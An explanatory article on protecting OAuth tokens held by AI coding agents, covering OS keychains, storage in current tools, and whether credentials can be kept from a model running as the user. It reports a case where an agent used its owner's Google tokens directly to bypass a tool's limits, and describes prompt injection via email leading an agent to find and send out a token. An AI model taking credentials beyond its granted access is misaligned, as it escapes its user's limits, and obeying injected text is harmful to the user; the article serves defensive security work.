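# Protecting OAuth 2.0 tokens used by AI agents: operating-system keychains and keeping credentials from the model

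## How an AI agent comes to hold OAuth tokens

An AI agent is a language model joined to an ordinary program that carries out actions for it, such as reading files, running commands or calling online services. OAuth 2.0 is the standard way for a person to give such a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program receives a token, a string of characters that the online service, such as a mail service or code host, accepts as proof of permission. With the usual kind of token, the service checks only the string, so anyone who copies it has the same access to the account as the agent.

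Desktop programs have held tokens like this for years. An agent differs in that its developer did not write most of the commands it will run. A model composes them during the task, partly from text that strangers wrote, and they usually run with all of the user's permissions.

### The OAuth flow, with a mailbox

Before OAuth, people who wanted an application to access their photos or mail had to give it their password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text. It got access to the whole account, and the owner could not limit what it reached or for how long. The owner could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any one application exposed everything the password protected.

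OAuth defines four roles. The resource owner is the person who owns the data, and the client is the program that requests access to it. The resource server holds the data, and the authorization server signs the owner in and issues tokens. For a Gmail mailbox, Google runs both servers.

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent on her laptop to find every customer email about a certain crash. The agent has no access to her mailbox yet. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* sets out what happens next:

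1. The client generates a long random string, the code verifier, and computes a hash of it, the code challenge. Computing the hash is easy, and working back from the hash to the verifier is impractical.
2. The client opens the developer's normal browser at Google's sign-in page. The request carries the client's ID, the challenge, the permissions it wants, and a return address on the laptop itself, where the client is now listening.
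3. The developer signs in and sees a consent screen with the application's name and the access it is asking for. She approves.
4. Google sends the browser to the return address with an authorization code, which is short-lived and works once.
5. The client sends the code to Google together with the original verifier. Google hashes the verifier, compares the result with the challenge from step 2, and returns the tokens if the two match.
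6. The client calls the Gmail API with the access token in a header of the request, and the messages come back.

The verifier and challenge make up an extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). It exists because another program on the same laptop may be able to catch the code in step 4. *OAuth 2.0 for Native Apps* (Denniss and Bradley, 2017) explains that such a program could not use the code without the verifier. The document also requires the separate browser in step 2, since a sign-in window inside the application would let the application copy the password and cookies. Both measures protect the sign-in but not the tokens after step 5.

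The reply in step 5 contains two tokens. The access token is the one the Gmail API accepts. In Google's sample reply, it lasts 3,920 seconds, a little over an hour. Its type is "Bearer", meaning it works for anyone who presents it. Hardt acknowledges that the framework gives the resource server no way to check that the client presenting a token is the client that received it.

When the access token expires an hour later, the client sends the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, without opening a browser or needing the developer to be present. The client sends the refresh token only to the authorization server, never to the Gmail API. Google always issues a refresh token to installed applications, and it stays valid until it expires or the user revokes access. Google also limits how many refresh tokens it issues for each user and tells developers to keep them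 in long-term storage, so an application can't sensibly avoid storing a refresh token by requesting a new one each time it starts.

A stolen access token gives a thief access to mail for about an hour, while a stolen refresh token can give access until somebody notices the theft and revokes the token.

Either token's scope, the set of named permissions that the developer approved in step 3, determines what the token allows. Google's list for Gmail includes one scope for reading messages and settings, one for sending, one that allows reading, composing and sending, and one that adds immediate permanent deletion. Reading is enough to find crash reports, and a thief with a read-only token could not send mail in the developer's name. But the read-only scope covers the whole mailbox. Apart from scopes for add-ons that run inside Gmail, no scope on the list limits reading of message text to one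 folder or one sender. The thief could therefore read password-reset links sent by other services and might use them to take over the developer's accounts there.

Timing is a further difficulty because the developer consented once, with one task in mind. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, points out that an agent may act on that consent hundreds of calls later, in ways the developer never specifically pictured. OAuth can establish that the grant is still valid, but not whether the developer would still want it used this way.

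### Model, harness and context

The flow above treats the client as one program. Inside an agent there is a division that matters a great deal for tokens.

The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary program around it, which calls the model and carries out the actions the model requests. Anthropic's *Glossary* describes the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* similarly describes the harness as an application layer around a language model, and puts OpenAI's Codex in the same class.

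A tool is an action the harness makes available, such as reading a file, running a shell command or searching mail. The context is the text the model works from: the user's messages, standing instructions, the contents of files it has read, and the result of each tool call so far.

To search the mailbox, the model outputs a request to use the mail tool with certain search terms. The harness adds the stored access token to the request, calls Gmail, and puts the returned messages into the context. Then it calls the model again. The model doesn't need the token at any point in this loop.

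Keeping the token from the model would be easy if the mail tool were the only tool, but a coding agent also has a shell. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command the user could run in a terminal, subject to any approval the harness requires. The model can therefore generate a command that reads the file where the harness stores its tokens, and when the harness runs it, the output enters the context like any other result.

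A session is one conversation with its own context. The developer can close it and resume it the next day because the harness saves it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the user's home directory.

Most agents get at least some of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. The programs that provide the tools are MCP servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the level at the start of the year. (Remote MCP servers used to keep "sessions" of their own, as a record of the connection. The July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) describes as the largest since launch, moves to a stateless core that no longer relies on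 them. An agent's session is a separate thing and continues as before.)

An MCP server can be local or remote, and this determines which token is on the laptop. A local server is a process that the harness starts on the same machine. Under *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification, a local server should take its credentials from its environment. A local MCP server for Gmail would therefore hold the Gmail token itself. With a remote server, the harness goes through an OAuth flow much like the one above and receives a token for the MCP server, which keeps a separate credential for Gmail. Someone who steals the laptop's token can't use it with Gmail directly, but they can use it to request the mail through the MCP server, which may be just as harmful to the developer.

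### The token for the AI service and the tokens for everything else

The developer's laptop already held an OAuth token before she connected her mailbox. On first launch, Claude Code and Codex each open a browser window for the user to sign in to the AI service, as Anthropic's *Authentication* and OpenAI's *Authentication* describe. The harness keeps the resulting credential, renews it in the background, and uses it mainly to send requests to the model on the user's account.

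This sign-in token and the mailbox token differ in who issues them, what they give access to and where the user goes to revoke them. Changing the Gmail grant has no effect on the AI account, and signing out of the AI service does not by itself revoke the Gmail token. A thief who has the sign-in token can use the model at the developer's expense, while one who has the mailbox token can read her mail.

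In practice, the sign-in token and the tokens for connected services are not fully separate. A user can attach MCP servers, called connectors, to a claude.ai account, and a full sign-in lets Claude Code fetch them. The sign-in token can therefore also give access to connected services. For scripts and automated builds, Anthropic offers a weaker credential that lasts a year but can only be used for model requests, not to fetch connectors. Tools may also store both kinds of token together. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that, on a Linux installation, the tokens for connected MCP servers had their own entry in the file that Claude Code uses for its login. SecretSpec has a commercial reason to criticize this storage, since its product is an interface to secret stores, but the file location matches Anthropic's own documentation.

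### Where the mailbox token can rest

OAuth standardises how a client obtains and renews a token but leaves the client to decide how to store it locally. Hardt requires that access and refresh tokens stay confidential "in transit and storage". He specifies TLS encryption for transit but no mechanism for storage on the user's machine. Google's *Best Practices* advises developers to use each platform's secure store, but the authorization server cannot check whether an application does so.

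Where the Gmail token goes depends on who wrote the harness or the mail tool, but both tokens start in process memory when Google's reply arrives. A client that calls Gmail directly can't avoid this, because it needs the access token in memory to put it in a request.

Memory is lost when the program exits, so the client has to save at least the refresh token somewhere more lasting. One choice is a file on disk, usually with permissions set so that only the developer's account can open it. This keeps out other people with accounts on the machine, but not a same-user process, meaning any program that runs under the developer's account. A backup of her home directory will probably also include the file.

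The other choice is the keychain, the operating system's own credential store: Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows, or a Secret Service such as GNOME Keyring on Linux. Nylas, a company that sells email APIs, recommends that desktop mail applications store the refresh token in the keychain and keep the access token only in memory. Keychains encrypt secrets on disk and tie access to the logged-in user. One of the main disputes in this field is how much protection that access restriction gives when the agent runs as the logged-in user.

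Environment variables, the named values that a process receives when it starts, are another common place to keep tokens. A local MCP server is supposed to get its credentials from them, and they are also convenient for scripts. By default, a process passes its environment variables to every process it starts, so a token in the harness's environment also reaches the commands the harness runs for the model, unless the harness removes the token first.

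From there the token travels in a request header. TLS encrypts it in transit, but it is readable at both ends and at any company proxy that decrypts the traffic. Google also accepts the token in the request URL, but recommends the header where possible because servers tend to log URLs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) prohibits putting the token in the URL of requests to MCP servers.

Somebody put the token in those places on purpose, but a Gmail token should not be in the model's context. It gets there through a tool result, when the model reads a configuration file that happens to contain it or a failing program prints the full request, including the header, in its error message. The harness then includes that text in later calls to the model, which for most agents means sending it to the AI company's servers. The model can also copy the token into whatever it writes next, such as a bug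 report or a commit.

Tokens that pass through the other places can also end up in logs, including server logs, debugging output and, for an agent, the session transcript. If a token enters the context of a session that the harness saves in plaintext, the disk will hold an unencrypted copy even if the original is encrypted in the keychain. Deleting copies one at a time is therefore unreliable. Revoking the grant works better because it invalidates every copy of the refresh token, and Google lets both the user and the application do it.

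### How tokens get exposed

Three causes of exposure run through the arguments over what to do about all this.

One threat is an infostealer, malware that runs as the user and collects saved passwords, cookies and tokens from a computer. Infostealers long predate AI agents. They search for stored copies directly, without going through the model, and have the same permissions as the developer's other programs, so the harness's approval prompts don't stop them. The harm they can do depends on where the copies are, what the operating system requires before releasing them, and how useful a token is on another machine.

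Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that a model follows as if its user had written it. Anthropic defines it as hostile instructions that try to redirect the agent toward actions nobody asked for. For example, anyone who knows the developer's address can send her an email, and the agent will put that email into its context when it searches for crash reports. If the model follows the instructions in the email, it may look for a token and send it out. It may also use the mail tool as the attacker wishes without taking the token, and keeping the token secret doesn't prevent this.

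The remaining cause involves no attacker. An agent can take a credential because it helps finish the task. Suppose the developer asks for a change to a shared repository, but the agent's own token lacks permission. The model has a shell, and if it finds a more powerful token that she keeps for another purpose, it can use that token to make the change. The command may be ordinary and nobody intended harm, but she never gave the agent that access. Since no hostile text is involved, filtering for it would not help.

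A defence can work well against one of these and do very little about another. That is a large part of why people disagree about where the protection belongs. There are five main views:

- Tokens belong in the operating system's keychain, which encrypts them on disk and can restrict which programs read them without a prompt.
- A keychain that opens for the user also opens for an agent running as that user, so the agent needs a separate user account, or some equally firm boundary, between itself and the tokens.
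- The agent should never have the token at all, and a broker, a separate service that holds the real token, should add it to the agent's requests.
- Some tokens will leak whatever anyone does, so the issuer should make them hard to use once stolen, with short lifetimes and with sender-constrained tokens, which work only alongside proof that the sender holds a particular private key.
- An agent can do damage with a token that it never sees, so the thing to limit is what the agent may do, through narrow scopes, approval for risky actions, and a sandbox that restricts which files and network addresses its code can reach.

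## The case for storing tokens in the operating system's keychain

In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits looked at where software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) kept its credentials, and mostly found plaintext files. Its *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* covers official MCP servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, along with several third-party tools. Many of the credentials were API keys, which do the same job as access tokens but often have no expiry date. The servers typically read their credentials from a configuration file that the chat application managed. On a Mac, Claude Desktop created that file with permissions that let every account on the machine read it. The Cursor and Windsurf editors gave their conversation logs the same permissions, and those logs included any key a user had pasted into the chat.

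A community-made server for the design tool Figma saved the user's token in a file with default permissions that, on some systems, let other accounts write to it as well. An attacker could replace the token with one for their own account, and the victim would then unknowingly save confidential designs to that account.

Trail of Bits listed four ways a plaintext file can leak. Malware running as the user can look for it at a predictable path. A flaw in an unrelated program may let an attacker read files. Other users of a shared machine can open it if the permissions allow, and a backup tool can copy it to cloud storage. Stricter permissions help mainly against other users of a shared machine. The firm therefore recommended the operating system's credential store over a plaintext file, even one that only its owner can read.

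Some of this is now out of date. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps its credentials in the Keychain on macOS, and OpenAI's Codex can use the system store on all three platforms. On Linux, Claude Code still writes credentials to a plaintext file that only the owner can open. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) surveyed 14 AI tools and found many that keep credentials in predictable plaintext files, including one that stores every configured API key that way. Netwrix is a security vendor and the article promotes a credential scanner, so its findings are better treated as leads than as settled facts.

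### What a keychain adds to file permissions

All four of those leaks require only read access to a file. Tokens in files can also leak by accident, and agents make that more likely. For example, a developer might commit a whole configuration directory or copy her home directory into a container image. A model might search the disk for an error message and get back a matching line that contains a token.

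If the token is in a keychain, each of these exposes encrypted data at most. To get the token itself, a program has to run on that machine, in the user's session, and make a specific request to the credential store. This restricts access much more than keeping the token in a file, where anything that can read the file can get the token.

The encryption also depends on the user's login. GNOME, whose keyring is the usual store on many Linux desktops, says this protects against someone reading the disk of a machine that is switched off, and against another user opening the keyring file or contacting the running keyring service. However, someone who copies the keyring file can try to guess the password offline, and GNOME warns that if the login password also opens the keyring, a weak one exposes everything in it.

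Supporters can also point out that the keychain takes little effort to use. It is already on the machine, the user has no server to run, and a tool needs only a few calls to save and retrieve a token. macOS also allows control over which programs can read an item, which ordinary file permissions do not.

### macOS: a list of trusted programs for each item

On macOS, an item in the traditional keychain has an access-control list. As Apple's *Access Control Lists* explains, each entry in the list pairs certain operations, such as decrypting, with the applications that may carry them out. When a program asks to use an item, macOS goes through the following steps:

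1. It looks for an entry that covers the operation, and denies the request if there is none.
2. If the program is among that entry's trusted applications, macOS grants the request without telling the user.
3. For any other program, macOS shows a dialog with the choices Deny, Allow and Always Allow. Always Allow adds the program to the list, so the dialog doesn't appear for it again.

The keychain gives developers a sensible default. According to Apple's *SecAccessCreate* documentation, only the program that created an item can decrypt it without a dialog. Any program may use the item to encrypt, which reveals nothing. Changing the list of trusted programs always brings up a dialog, so malware can't quietly add itself.

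Suppose the harness from the mailbox example saves its Gmail refresh token this way. If an infostealer running under the developer's account requests the token, she sees an unexpected dialog naming that credential. She can deny the request, and she now knows that something is wrong. The protection depends on her answer, however. If she chooses Always Allow for a general-purpose program, such as a script interpreter, other scripts run by that interpreter may get the same access.

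The list works only if macOS can recognise a program after an update. macOS uses the program's code signature, a cryptographic seal that identifies the developer and shows that nobody has altered the program since it was signed. Codex's developers had trouble with this in their own test builds. Codex's *Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, a change to the program's source code, lets users avoid the keychain. Its author explains that without signed builds, developers would have to grant keychain access again for every new build. How a tool creates its keychain item also matters, and the security company Silverfort has published a relevant finding about Claude Code's item.

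macOS also has a second, newer keychain. Apple's *TN3137*, a technical note on the two, calls the older one the file-based keychain and the newer one the data protection keychain, which came to the Mac from the iPhone. The newer keychain has no list of trusted programs. It uses access groups, which are named sets of items, and a program can reach only the groups that its signature entitles it to. Apple has to authorise those entitlements through a provisioning profile, a file that the developer packages with the application. Apple's *Keychain data protection* adds that only applications from the same developer can share items. A user therefore can't let a stranger's program in by clicking the wrong button.

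The newer keychain can also require a fingerprint before it releases an item. That would suit a password someone uses once a day, but it is awkward for a refresh token that an agent needs every hour, when the user may be away.

Apple recommends the newer keychain by default and describes the older one as on the road to deprecation, but command-line agents will often use the older one anyway. The newer keychain requires a provisioning profile, which needs the folder structure of a Mac application. Command-line tools don't normally have that structure, although a developer can wrap a tool in a dummy application. Background services that run outside a user's login can't use the newer keychain. Apple's recommended programming interface also saves to the older keychain unless the developer sets an option.

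On macOS, another process running as the same user normally can't read an unlocked item silently. With the older keychain, the user decides whether to allow access, while with the newer one, access depends on the program's signature.

### Windows: protection by user

On Windows, the Data Protection API (DPAPI) encrypts data and returns it to the program to store, while Credential Manager stores named credentials itself.

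Microsoft's *Windows Data Protection* (2001) describes how DPAPI worked in Windows XP. Windows derives a key from the user's logon credential, normally a hash of the password, and uses it to encrypt a long random secret called the MasterKey. For each piece of data, DPAPI combines the MasterKey with fresh random bytes to produce a new key, encrypts the data with that key, and then discards it. Only the random bytes are stored with the encrypted data. To decrypt the data, DPAPI has to derive the key again, which requires the MasterKey and therefore the user's logon, so someone with a copy of the disk still has to guess the password.

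On a company network, a domain controller, the server that manages company logins, can also decrypt a backup copy of the MasterKey. This lets users who forget their passwords keep their data, but anyone who controls the server can presumably decrypt that copy too.

The ciphers in the 2001 article are dated, but the access boundary is the same. Microsoft's current reference page, *CryptProtectData function (dpapi.h)*, states that typically only a user with the same logon credential can decrypt the data, and usually only on the same computer. That rule does not distinguish between programs, and Microsoft acknowledged in 2001 that all applications running under the same user could access any protected data they knew about.

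DPAPI offers two partial remedies. A program can supply its own secret, which DPAPI then also requires for decryption, but the program must keep that secret somewhere, and Microsoft warned against leaving it in an unprotected file. A program can also have Windows ask the user for an extra password for one piece of data, but an agent that renews tokens in the background can't rely on somebody being there to type it.

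Windows Credential Manager protects domain passwords more strongly than OAuth tokens. According to Microsoft's *CREDENTIALW structure (wincred.h)*, only Windows' own authentication components can read back a stored domain password. An OAuth token is stored as a generic credential because Windows doesn't use it to sign in to anything, and Microsoft's *Kinds of Credentials* says that user processes can read and write generic credentials. Another process running as the same user can therefore read the token without a prompt.

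Size is a more practical obstacle. A Windows Credential Manager item can hold at most 2,560 bytes, or 1,280 characters if a program saves text at two bytes per character, as Windows software often does. A short random token fits easily, but some services issue much longer tokens that contain signed information about the user, and a tool may need to store an access token, a refresh token and their details together. The Mac is less restrictive. In a 2013 talk for developers, an Apple engineer said a couple of hundred bytes was fine and kilobytes "probably fine". If a credential exceeds the Windows limit, the tool has to split it across several items, keep it in a file encrypted with DPAPI, or stop using Credential Manager.

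Developers should also check how long Windows keeps the item and on which computers. One setting deletes it when the user logs off, and another keeps it, but only on that computer. A third makes it available to the same user on other computers, which most people wouldn't want for a Gmail token.

### Linux: a keyring that opens at login

Linux desktops share an interface called the Secret Service, which developers from the two main desktop projects, GNOME and KDE, designed together. *Secret Service API Draft* (Walter and Leupold, 2026) describes a service that runs in the user's login session and communicates with programs over D-Bus, the Linux desktop's message system. The service groups secrets into lockable collections. A program finds an item by its attributes, such as an account name, unlocks the collection if necessary, and receives the secret. The service may store the attributes unencrypted,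 so a tool should never put any part of a token in them.

A dialog may appear when a program asks to unlock a collection. It usually asks for the password, whereas the macOS dialog asks whether a particular program may read a particular item. Once a collection is open, the service may release its contents to every program in the session or only to the one that opened it. Walter and Leupold leave that choice to whoever builds the service, and their draft does not require any access control.

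GNOME Keyring normally unlocks the login keyring when the user logs in. On a typical GNOME desktop, as on Windows, any other process with that user's privileges can then silently read anything stored there, including the token.

The developers did this on purpose. GNOME calls it "security theater" to suggest that one program in a session can keep information from another. A hostile program in the same session could read the keyring's memory or watch what the user types into another window, so a dialog would offer little protection. GNOME is open to separating programs, but lists what the desktop would need first, including a trustworthy way to display prompts, restrictions on each application, and signed applications that access lists could refer to.

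This policy has an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Red Hat's *CVE-2018-19358* records that local users can retrieve login credentials from an unlocked keyring over D-Bus. Red Hat decided that this was not a vulnerability in the keyring, because Linux does not fully separate a user's applications without sandboxes, containers or similar tools. GNOME disputes the entry because it holds that untrusted programs should not be able to connect to the session's D-Bus socket. One practical defence is to leave the socket out of the sandbox that runs the agent's commands, though any tool in the sandbox that legitimately needs a token then loses access too.

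### Can only Codex read Codex's tokens?

According to a comment in the Codex change mentioned earlier, no other program can read the tokens for MCP servers that Codex keeps in the keyring unless the user specifically allows it. The comment makes no distinction between operating systems.

The comment fairly describes the default access-control list on macOS, provided that Codex has a stable signature. It is wrong about Windows if the token is a generic credential, and about GNOME Keyring once the login keyring is open. In both cases, other programs running as the user can read the token without asking, so the user never grants the access that the comment mentions.

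According to the next comment in the same file, other applications running as the same user can read Codex's plaintext credentials file. This is true on every platform. On Windows or GNOME, switching from the file to the keyring protects the token from exposure through backups, accidental commits and programs that can only read files, but not from another program that requests it from the keyring.

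### An encryption key in the keychain and the tokens on disk

A tool can keep an encryption key in the keychain and store the encrypted token elsewhere. Electron, the framework behind many desktop applications, including Microsoft's editor VS Code, provides a feature called safeStorage for this. On macOS and Linux, Electron generates the key and keeps it in the system's store. On Windows, it uses DPAPI. According to Electron, the application passes in a token and gets back an array of encrypted bytes, which it saves in its own file or database.

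This avoids the size limit on Windows, since only the disk limits how much the application can store. The application also needs only one keychain item instead of one for each token, so a Mac user may see one dialog rather than several. Nobody can read the tokens in a backup of the application's folder without the key.

The drawback is that a program that obtains this one key can decrypt all the tokens, including those the application saves later, until the application changes the key. How hard the key is to obtain depends on the platform. According to Electron's *safeStorage* documentation, the feature protects data on Windows from other users of the machine but not from other applications running as the same user. On Linux, protection depends on which secret store is present.

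On Linux machines without a secret store, Electron still encrypts the data, but with a password written into its own source code, so anybody can decrypt it. An application can detect this by checking whether Electron's storage backend is "basic_text", and can then refuse to save the token.

VS Code uses this design for its extensions, which users install from many different publishers. Netwrix reports that the editor keeps the extensions' secrets in an encrypted database and that any process running as the user can get the key from the system's keychain. The claim about the key is accurate for Windows and GNOME but overstated for macOS, where an unknown program would normally trigger a dialog. Netwrix also objects that extensions run without a sandbox and share the editor's permissions, which is true on every platform. An access-control list that trusts VS Code is therefore of little use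 against a malicious extension.

### What current tools do

The table's entries for Claude Code and Codex come from the makers' documentation and code, supplemented by SecretSpec. The entries for GitHub Copilot CLI, Gemini CLI and VS Code come mainly from Netwrix's May 2026 survey and are worth checking against the installed version.

| Tool | macOS | Windows | Linux | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
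| Claude Code | Keychain; plaintext file if the Keychain is unavailable | Plaintext file in the user's profile folder | Plaintext file that only the owner can open | Anthropic; SecretSpec |
| Codex, sign-in to the AI service | Plaintext file or Keychain, depending on a setting | Plaintext file or system store, depending on a setting | Plaintext file or system store, depending on a setting | OpenAI |
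| Codex, tokens for MCP servers | Keychain by default; plaintext file if that fails | System store by default; plaintext file if that fails | System store by default; plaintext file if that fails | Codex |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Keychain | Credential Manager | Secret Service; plaintext file if there is none | Netwrix |
| Gemini CLI | Google sign-in saved locally, format not stated; API keys in environment variables or a plaintext file | Same | Same | Netwrix |
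| VS Code, extension secrets | Encrypted database, key in Keychain | Encrypted database, protected by DPAPI | Encrypted database, key in the secret store | Netwrix; Electron |

Sources differ on which file holds Claude Code's tokens for MCP servers. SecretSpec examined `~/.claude/.credentials.json` on Linux, in version 2.1.257. Netwrix, which gives no version number, names `~/.claude.json` and `.mcp.json` in the project folder.

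SecretSpec and Netwrix are probably describing different tokens. SecretSpec looked at tokens that Claude Code obtained through the OAuth flow, while Netwrix lists server configuration files, where users sometimes type in a token by hand. On macOS, Claude Code appears to store the OAuth tokens in the Keychain, since Netwrix cites a bug report about a Keychain item that contained the MCP tokens but was missing the main login.

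A keychain does not protect a token that someone has typed into a configuration file. The project file is especially risky because teams are supposed to commit it so that everyone gets the same servers. A token committed this way stays in the repository's history even after someone deletes the line. Netwrix recommends putting the name of an environment variable in the file instead of the token.

Netwrix also found a problem with Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows machine. The subsystem makes the Windows disk visible to Linux, and its default permissions let every Linux account read everything on that disk. As a result, every Linux account may be able to read a credentials file that Windows restricts to one user.

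### What a careful implementation has to handle

Choosing the keychain determines where the token is stored when everything works. Grafana, a monitoring software company, publishes gcx, a command-line tool that people can run themselves or through an agent. Grafana's *Keychain credential storage* describes in unusual detail what gcx does when something goes wrong.

gcx keeps the token in the system's store and writes only a reference to it in a configuration file. It ties each reference to the location of that file, the entry and field that the credential belongs to, and the server that should receive it. If somebody copies the file elsewhere, the reference in the copy doesn't work. If somebody changes the server address, gcx rejects the credential before sending anything over the network.

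That last check guards against an attack that a keychain can't stop by itself. An agent often works in a repository that strangers wrote, which may include a configuration file for one of the agent's tools. If that file gave an attacker's address as the server, the keychain would still release the token, because the right program requested it, and the program would send it to the attacker. gcx also won't send a token from an environment variable to a server address that it picked up automatically from a repository. A repository's configuration file can't switch gcx to plaintext storage unless the user has deliberately selected that file.

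Some sandboxes cause a less obvious failure by letting a command read from the credential store but not write to it. The tool starts normally and uses its stored refresh token to request a new access token. Many servers also issue a new refresh token at this point and cancel the old one. The tool can't save the new refresh token, so it is lost when the tool exits. The next command reads the cancelled token from the keychain, and the user has to sign in again without knowing why.

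To prevent this, gcx tests the store before every login and renewal. It writes a random, non-secret value, reads it back and deletes it, because a read-only check would miss the problem. If any step fails, gcx stops before contacting the server and leaves the existing login unchanged.

Grafana recommends running the same command outside the sandbox, through the agent's approval process if an agent issued it. This fixes the login but reduces isolation, because the command can then access the user's credential store and runs without the sandbox's other restrictions. A developer can limit the risk by approving only the one gcx command, or by running it herself in an ordinary terminal.

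If the store is locked, missing or too small for the token, gcx reports an error instead of writing the token to a plaintext file. Users who want plaintext have to turn the keychain off explicitly. A spelling mistake in the environment variable that controls this leaves the keychain on. When gcx writes a token to a file, it restricts access to the file's owner and prints a warning.

If a user turns the keychain off and then signs in again, gcx saves the new token in the file but can't delete the old one from the keychain, which it no longer contacts. Grafana tells users to remove the old entry themselves and treats this as essential when they are replacing a leaked token.

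By default, Codex tries to save MCP tokens in the operating system's keychain. If that fails for any reason, it logs a warning and writes them to a plaintext file. A user whose keychain was locked at the time may never notice. Codex tries to delete the file when a later save to the keychain succeeds, but a backup may already have copied it. Setting the storage option to "keyring" makes Codex fail instead of writing the file. A company can enforce that setting through its managed configuration, which overrides the user's own.

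### Machines with nobody logged in

Keychains are designed for computers where somebody has logged in at a screen. Agents increasingly run on build servers, in containers and on remote machines that people use through a terminal over SSH. The keychain may be missing in these environments, or it may be locked with no way to display the unlock dialog.

The keychain doesn't always work on a Mac either. The blogger oldeucryptoboi found that storing Claude Code's login only in the Keychain fails outside a graphical session, which rules it out for scheduled jobs and background agents. The post's solution is a script that copies the login from the Keychain to Claude Code's plaintext file, and the user has to rerun it after each renewal or new sign-in. The script works, but it leaves a plaintext copy of the credential on the machine alongside the encrypted one, so the credential is only as safe as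 the plaintext file.

For Codex on such machines, OpenAI prefers device-code sign-in, in which the user approves a one-time code in a browser on another computer. This gives the remote machine a separate login, which Codex still has to store there. If device-code sign-in isn't available, OpenAI suggests copying the plaintext login file from a machine that has a browser, but a user who has chosen the keychain may not have that file. For automated jobs, OpenAI recommends an API key instead.

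Grafana lets users supply a token through an environment variable when they can't unlock the store. The token then doesn't need to be on disk, but the commands the agent runs may inherit the variable.

A keychain can also be unlocked from a terminal. Grafana warns against putting the password in the command, where other processes could see it, and has a person type it instead. An unattended job has nobody to type the password, so it would have to be stored on the machine in a form the job can read. The token would then be little safer than in a plaintext file.

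## The case that a keychain cannot keep a token from an agent running as the same user

On a laptop where somebody has logged in, the keychain is open, and the objection to relying on it is that the agent is running in the same login. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An operating system grants permissions to user accounts, and a process has the permissions of the account it runs under.
2. An agent on the user's computer runs under the user's account, and so do the commands its model composes.
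3. Some of the user's own tools have to read the token without a prompt, or they couldn't work in the background.
4. The agent can therefore get the token without a prompt too.

The argument is older than AI agents. *(The Futility of) Keeping Secrets from Yourself* (2023) applies it to password managers, API keys and the encryption keys in copy-protection software. Other software on the user's machine can undo whatever a program does to protect a secret there. Malware running as the user can read a saved password from memory, or decrypt the browser's storage with the user's key.

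The first premise is not quite true of macOS, where the Keychain can control access by process, as Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs* notes. But an access-control list doesn't check who started the requesting program, or why. An agent with a shell can run the trusted program itself, and if that program outputs the token, no dialog appears. The argument therefore still holds on a Mac for any tool that outputs its token, but is weaker for one that only uses the token internally.

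### An agent that used its owner's Google tokens

In March 2026, the developer Daniele Polencic described a case of this in *You Can't Hide a Secret from a Process That Runs as You*. His agent was supposed to work with his Google account through a tool of his own. When the tool lacked a command the agent needed, the agent used his Google tokens directly to finish its task. No malware or prompt injection was involved.

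This matters because a tool's commands often limit an agent more tightly than the token's scope does. Suppose a mail tool offers search but not deletion, while its token's scope permits both. An agent with the token could bypass the tool and delete mail.

Polencic tried several ways to store the tokens so that his tool could use them but the agent could not. None worked, for reasons that apply to most desktop tools.

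A plaintext file fails at once. Its permissions can exclude other accounts, but the agent is running under the owner's.

A keychain that prompts on every read stops the agent from reading the token silently. But the tool then works only when somebody is there to answer, and a person who answers dozens of identical prompts a day will eventually click Always Allow.

Storing the refresh token and the access token separately may reduce the number of prompts, since the tool can read the access token freely while the long-lived refresh token stays behind a prompt. An agent that can read the access token can still use it until it expires, and then do the same with the next one. The separation limits how long a stolen copy is useful, which helps against a thief but does little against an agent already running on the machine.

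Polencic also tried a compiled helper, a small program that fetches the token for the tool. Compiling makes the code harder to read, but the agent can simply run the helper, as the tool does. The helper could try to check which program called it, but that check is weak when the agent can legitimately start the tool or edit it.

When fingerprint approval has a time window, the user approves once and further reads are allowed until the window ends. This is fine if the user's tool is the only program reading during that time, but an agent is usually active then, because its work triggered the request.

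Polencic's remaining attempt was code that holds the token inside the process and never hands it out. In principle this is the best of the six, since there is no output to capture. But the process still belongs to the user, and although operating systems restrict to varying degrees how far one program can inspect another's memory, they give users considerable power over their own processes, mainly so that developers can debug them. If the tool is a script in a folder the agent can write to, the agent can also change the script.

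This is one developer's account, so it doesn't show how often agents look for tokens. But the reasons for the failures don't depend on that. In each arrangement, the tool and the agent had the same permissions, so the agent could use any route to the token that the tool could.

### Prompts and unattended work

Only the two arrangements with prompts on the list require something that an agent can't supply for itself, but both fail. A prompt on every read makes unattended work impossible, and an approval window long enough to spare the user repeated prompts also lets the agent read the token without a new one.

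An agent that works through an eight-hour night needs eight access tokens if each lasts a little over an hour. Even if the keychain prompts only for the refresh token, the developer has to approve seven renewals while she is asleep. She can avoid this by making one approval last all night, but then every process in her account can read the refresh token during that time.

Kovyrin describes a related problem with a password manager in *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* (2026). A Touch ID prompt was informative when he had one terminal open and knew which command he had just run. With many agents running in parallel, he couldn't tell which one had triggered a prompt, which secret it was requesting or what would happen to that secret. Approving a prompt also gave short-term access to his vaults in general, so an agent could read secrets unrelated to its task.

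Kovyrin's answer was a macOS tool called Agent Secret, which sits between the agent and 1Password. The agent submits one command, a list of the secrets it needs and a reason. An approval prompt shows all of this along with the working directory, and if Kovyrin approves, only that command receives the secrets. His team has used it daily for months, with dozens of approvals on busy days.

This narrows what each approval covers, so the user no longer has to unlock a whole vault for a few minutes to run one command. It does not help when an agent runs overnight, because somebody still has to approve each request. The approved command also receives the real secret, and it may run a script that the agent has just written. Agent Secret can't yet write or update secrets, so it can't save the new refresh token that many servers issue at each renewal.

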